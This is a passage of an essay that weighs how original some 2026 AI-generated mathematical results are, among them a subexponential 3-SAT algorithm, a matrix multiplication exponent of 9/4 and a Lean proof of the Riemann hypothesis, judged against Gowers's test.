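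The pattern that Gowers set out to explain had therefore largely disappeared within two months. This doesn't refute his explanation, which was about how models search, not about counterexamples as such. The amount of computation is more relevant to it. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If testing one combination of ideas takes 1,000 tokens, 20 million tokens are enough to test 20,000 combinations. That is enough to try every combination of four decisions with ten options each, but not five. So either the typical proof needed few difficult decisions, or the model was already good at ruling out unpromising options.

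The model solved or partly solved about 9 percent of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, which fits both possibilities. The others may be the ones that need the deepest searches. It's hard to find out more, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that many of the leading mathematicians at a meeting in London criticised AI companies for withholding details and for publishing papers that people can hardly read.

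The most celebrated paper in the release was about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Earlier mathematicians could exclude only a narrowing region near 1. In The New York Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says a person who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal.

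The result surprised experts more than the method did. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined a proof of this result that did not also prove the Riemann hypothesis. But they also quote, with an added question mark, a description of the paper's originality as "nothing much". The paper introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by excluding others, and its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI said this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more computation than the others.

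Another paper in the release gets around an obstacle in a similar way to the proof of problem 1196. Since 1970, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a formula of the required kind. The model settled the question with a proof that needs no such definition.

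The proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist is perhaps the best match in the release for Gowers's test. These exceptional zeros of functions related to the zeta function would have made the primes behave very differently from what mathematicians expect. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal and others had tried for decades to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians soon posted increasingly simple versions of the proof. Ben Green of Oxford found an especially elegant one in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used AI models to reduce it to three pages based on more classical methods.

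Like the 2016 cap-set proof, this proof is short, establishes a long-sought result and prompted a rush of further work. But much of that work simplified the proof itself, whereas the cap-set method quickly solved other problems. The proof also rests on classical methods, which suggests that the ingredients were already available. That would fit Gowers's description of solutions that need only a small hint, although it could also mean that the hint was very hard to find.

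### A faster algorithm for 3-SAT

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions called clauses. Each clause has up to three parts, at least one of which must hold, as in "A is true or B is false or C is true". Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, even the best algorithm needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps for some fixed $\delta$ above zero. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that hundreds or even thousands of published results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this hypothesis.

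In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis with a different algorithm. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 without human input. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026), written with the help of Claude models, explains how the algorithm works.

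The algorithm counts the solutions by turning the problem into a sum over a network. Roughly speaking, one divides the clauses among $K$ groups and treats each group as a node. Every two nodes share an edge that carries a string of bits, the values on which the two groups must agree. A table $W_a$ at each node $a$ records which strings on its edges are acceptable. The algorithm has to compute

$$Z=\sum_{\text{all edge strings}}\ \prod_a W_a(\text{strings at }a)$$

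Going through every combination of strings would be no faster than trying every setting of the variables. With three nodes, however, multiplying three matrices gives the same sum, and there are fast methods for matrix multiplication. For larger networks, one standard approach is to look for a good order in which to add the terms. Another is to rewrite the problem as a sum of simple products, as fast matrix multiplication does.

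Anthropic's algorithm combines the two. Imagine that the nodes at either end of an edge have their own copies of its string, and that a test checks whether the copies are equal. For single bits $x$ and $y$, the test can be written with plus and minus signs:

$$[x=y]=1-x-y+2xy$$

The test on an edge equals 1 if the bits agree and 0 if they differ. The algorithm rewrites the tests on a whole set of edges together as a sum of positive and negative terms, in which the unwanted parts cancel. Each term takes little computation when computed in its own order, so the algorithm doesn't need one order that suits the whole network. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats this on the smaller network.

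The saving comes from the repetition. Let the running time be $2^{eS}$, where $S$ is the total number of bits on the edges, so that $e=1$ for the brute-force method. Each additional level of the procedure squares the number of nodes it can handle and multiplies $e$ by a constant, which is $1/\sqrt2$ in the version that Majdoddin analyses. Starting from two nodes, $\ell$ levels give

$$K=2^{2^\ell},\qquad e=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)^{\ell}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log_2 K}}$$

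With $2^{16}$ nodes, the exponent is a quarter of its original value, and with $2^{256}$ it is a sixteenth. Since $K$ can grow like a power of the number of clauses $m$, the running time is $2^{O(m/\sqrt{\log m})}$. For general formulas with $n$ variables, the slightly worse bound is $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. In both cases, the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $m$ or $n$, which refutes the hypothesis.

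The gain grows far too slowly with problem size to be useful. Majdoddin estimates that the original bound for general 3-SAT beats the best known algorithms only above about $2^{2.2\times10^{12}}$ variables, and lowers this threshold to $2^{8.6\times10^9}$. Tests on small problems would therefore have suggested that the algorithm failed, so a search that kept only measurable improvements would not have found it, as with the unit distance construction.

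Majdoddin's analysis also helps to separate what was new in Anthropic's method from what was recombined. With up to three tables, the method is no better than the sum-of-products approach. With four, if each edge string has $N$ possible values, it takes about $N^{3.93}$ steps, while either older approach alone needs at least $N^4$. Combining the two approaches therefore takes fewer steps than using either alone, even before any repetition.

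This result meets more of Gowers's test than most. Computer scientists had long assumed that the hypothesis was true, and small experiments would have discouraged anyone from pursuing the idea. Follow-up work appeared within weeks, some of it on the result's consequences. Brunner and colleagues show that a weaker hypothesis, which rules out running times of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero, can replace the old one in many arguments. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the saving from 3-SAT to every problem whose solutions a computer can check step by step. Majdoddin applies the method to other problems, which is closer to what happened after the cap-set proof.

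On the other hand, an algorithm is an example in Gowers's sense, and this one builds on familiar techniques. Claude had no human input, so no person gave it a hint, but it could have tried many approaches before this one. Two companies' models reached the same conclusion in the same month by different algorithms, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

### Matrix multiplication and the Riemann hypothesis

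In November, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (November 2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. With that exponent, doubling the size of two very large square matrices multiplies the work of finding their product by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools and about 5.2 for the best method known before 2026. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have given a factor of 4.

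The two parts of the proof fall on opposite sides of Gowers's distinction. The faster method OpenAI published in October is an example. The November paper shows that no method can do better, which is a statement about every possible algorithm and cannot be proved by finding a single algorithm. This result counts against the idea that AI's most important results are always examples, but that alone does not show how original the proof is.

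The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also a general proof. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge announced it on November 20, after working with Claude. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step is valid. Almost everyone had already believed the hypothesis, so any surprise must be in the method.

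Tao had said in March that mathematicians value such problems because they expect solving them to require either new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The proof should be a good place to look for one of these, but mathematicians expected to need months to understand it. Even if the proof is correct, it could be a very long combination of known techniques.

Little is public about how Claude arrived at it. Anthropic's account of another result about the zeta function gives some idea of how Claude works on such problems. One person mostly sent messages such as "keep going", which seem to have helped Claude get past its initial doubt about making progress. Copies of the model then reviewed the proofs, looked for counterexamples and proved the result again from scratch. This suggests that persistence and checking mattered, but it does not explain where the mathematical idea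 came from.

Gowers does not appear to have said publicly whether any result since August passes his test. He expected mathematicians to recognise such a proof when they saw it, but for the Riemann hypothesis someone will first have to extract the argument from the code.
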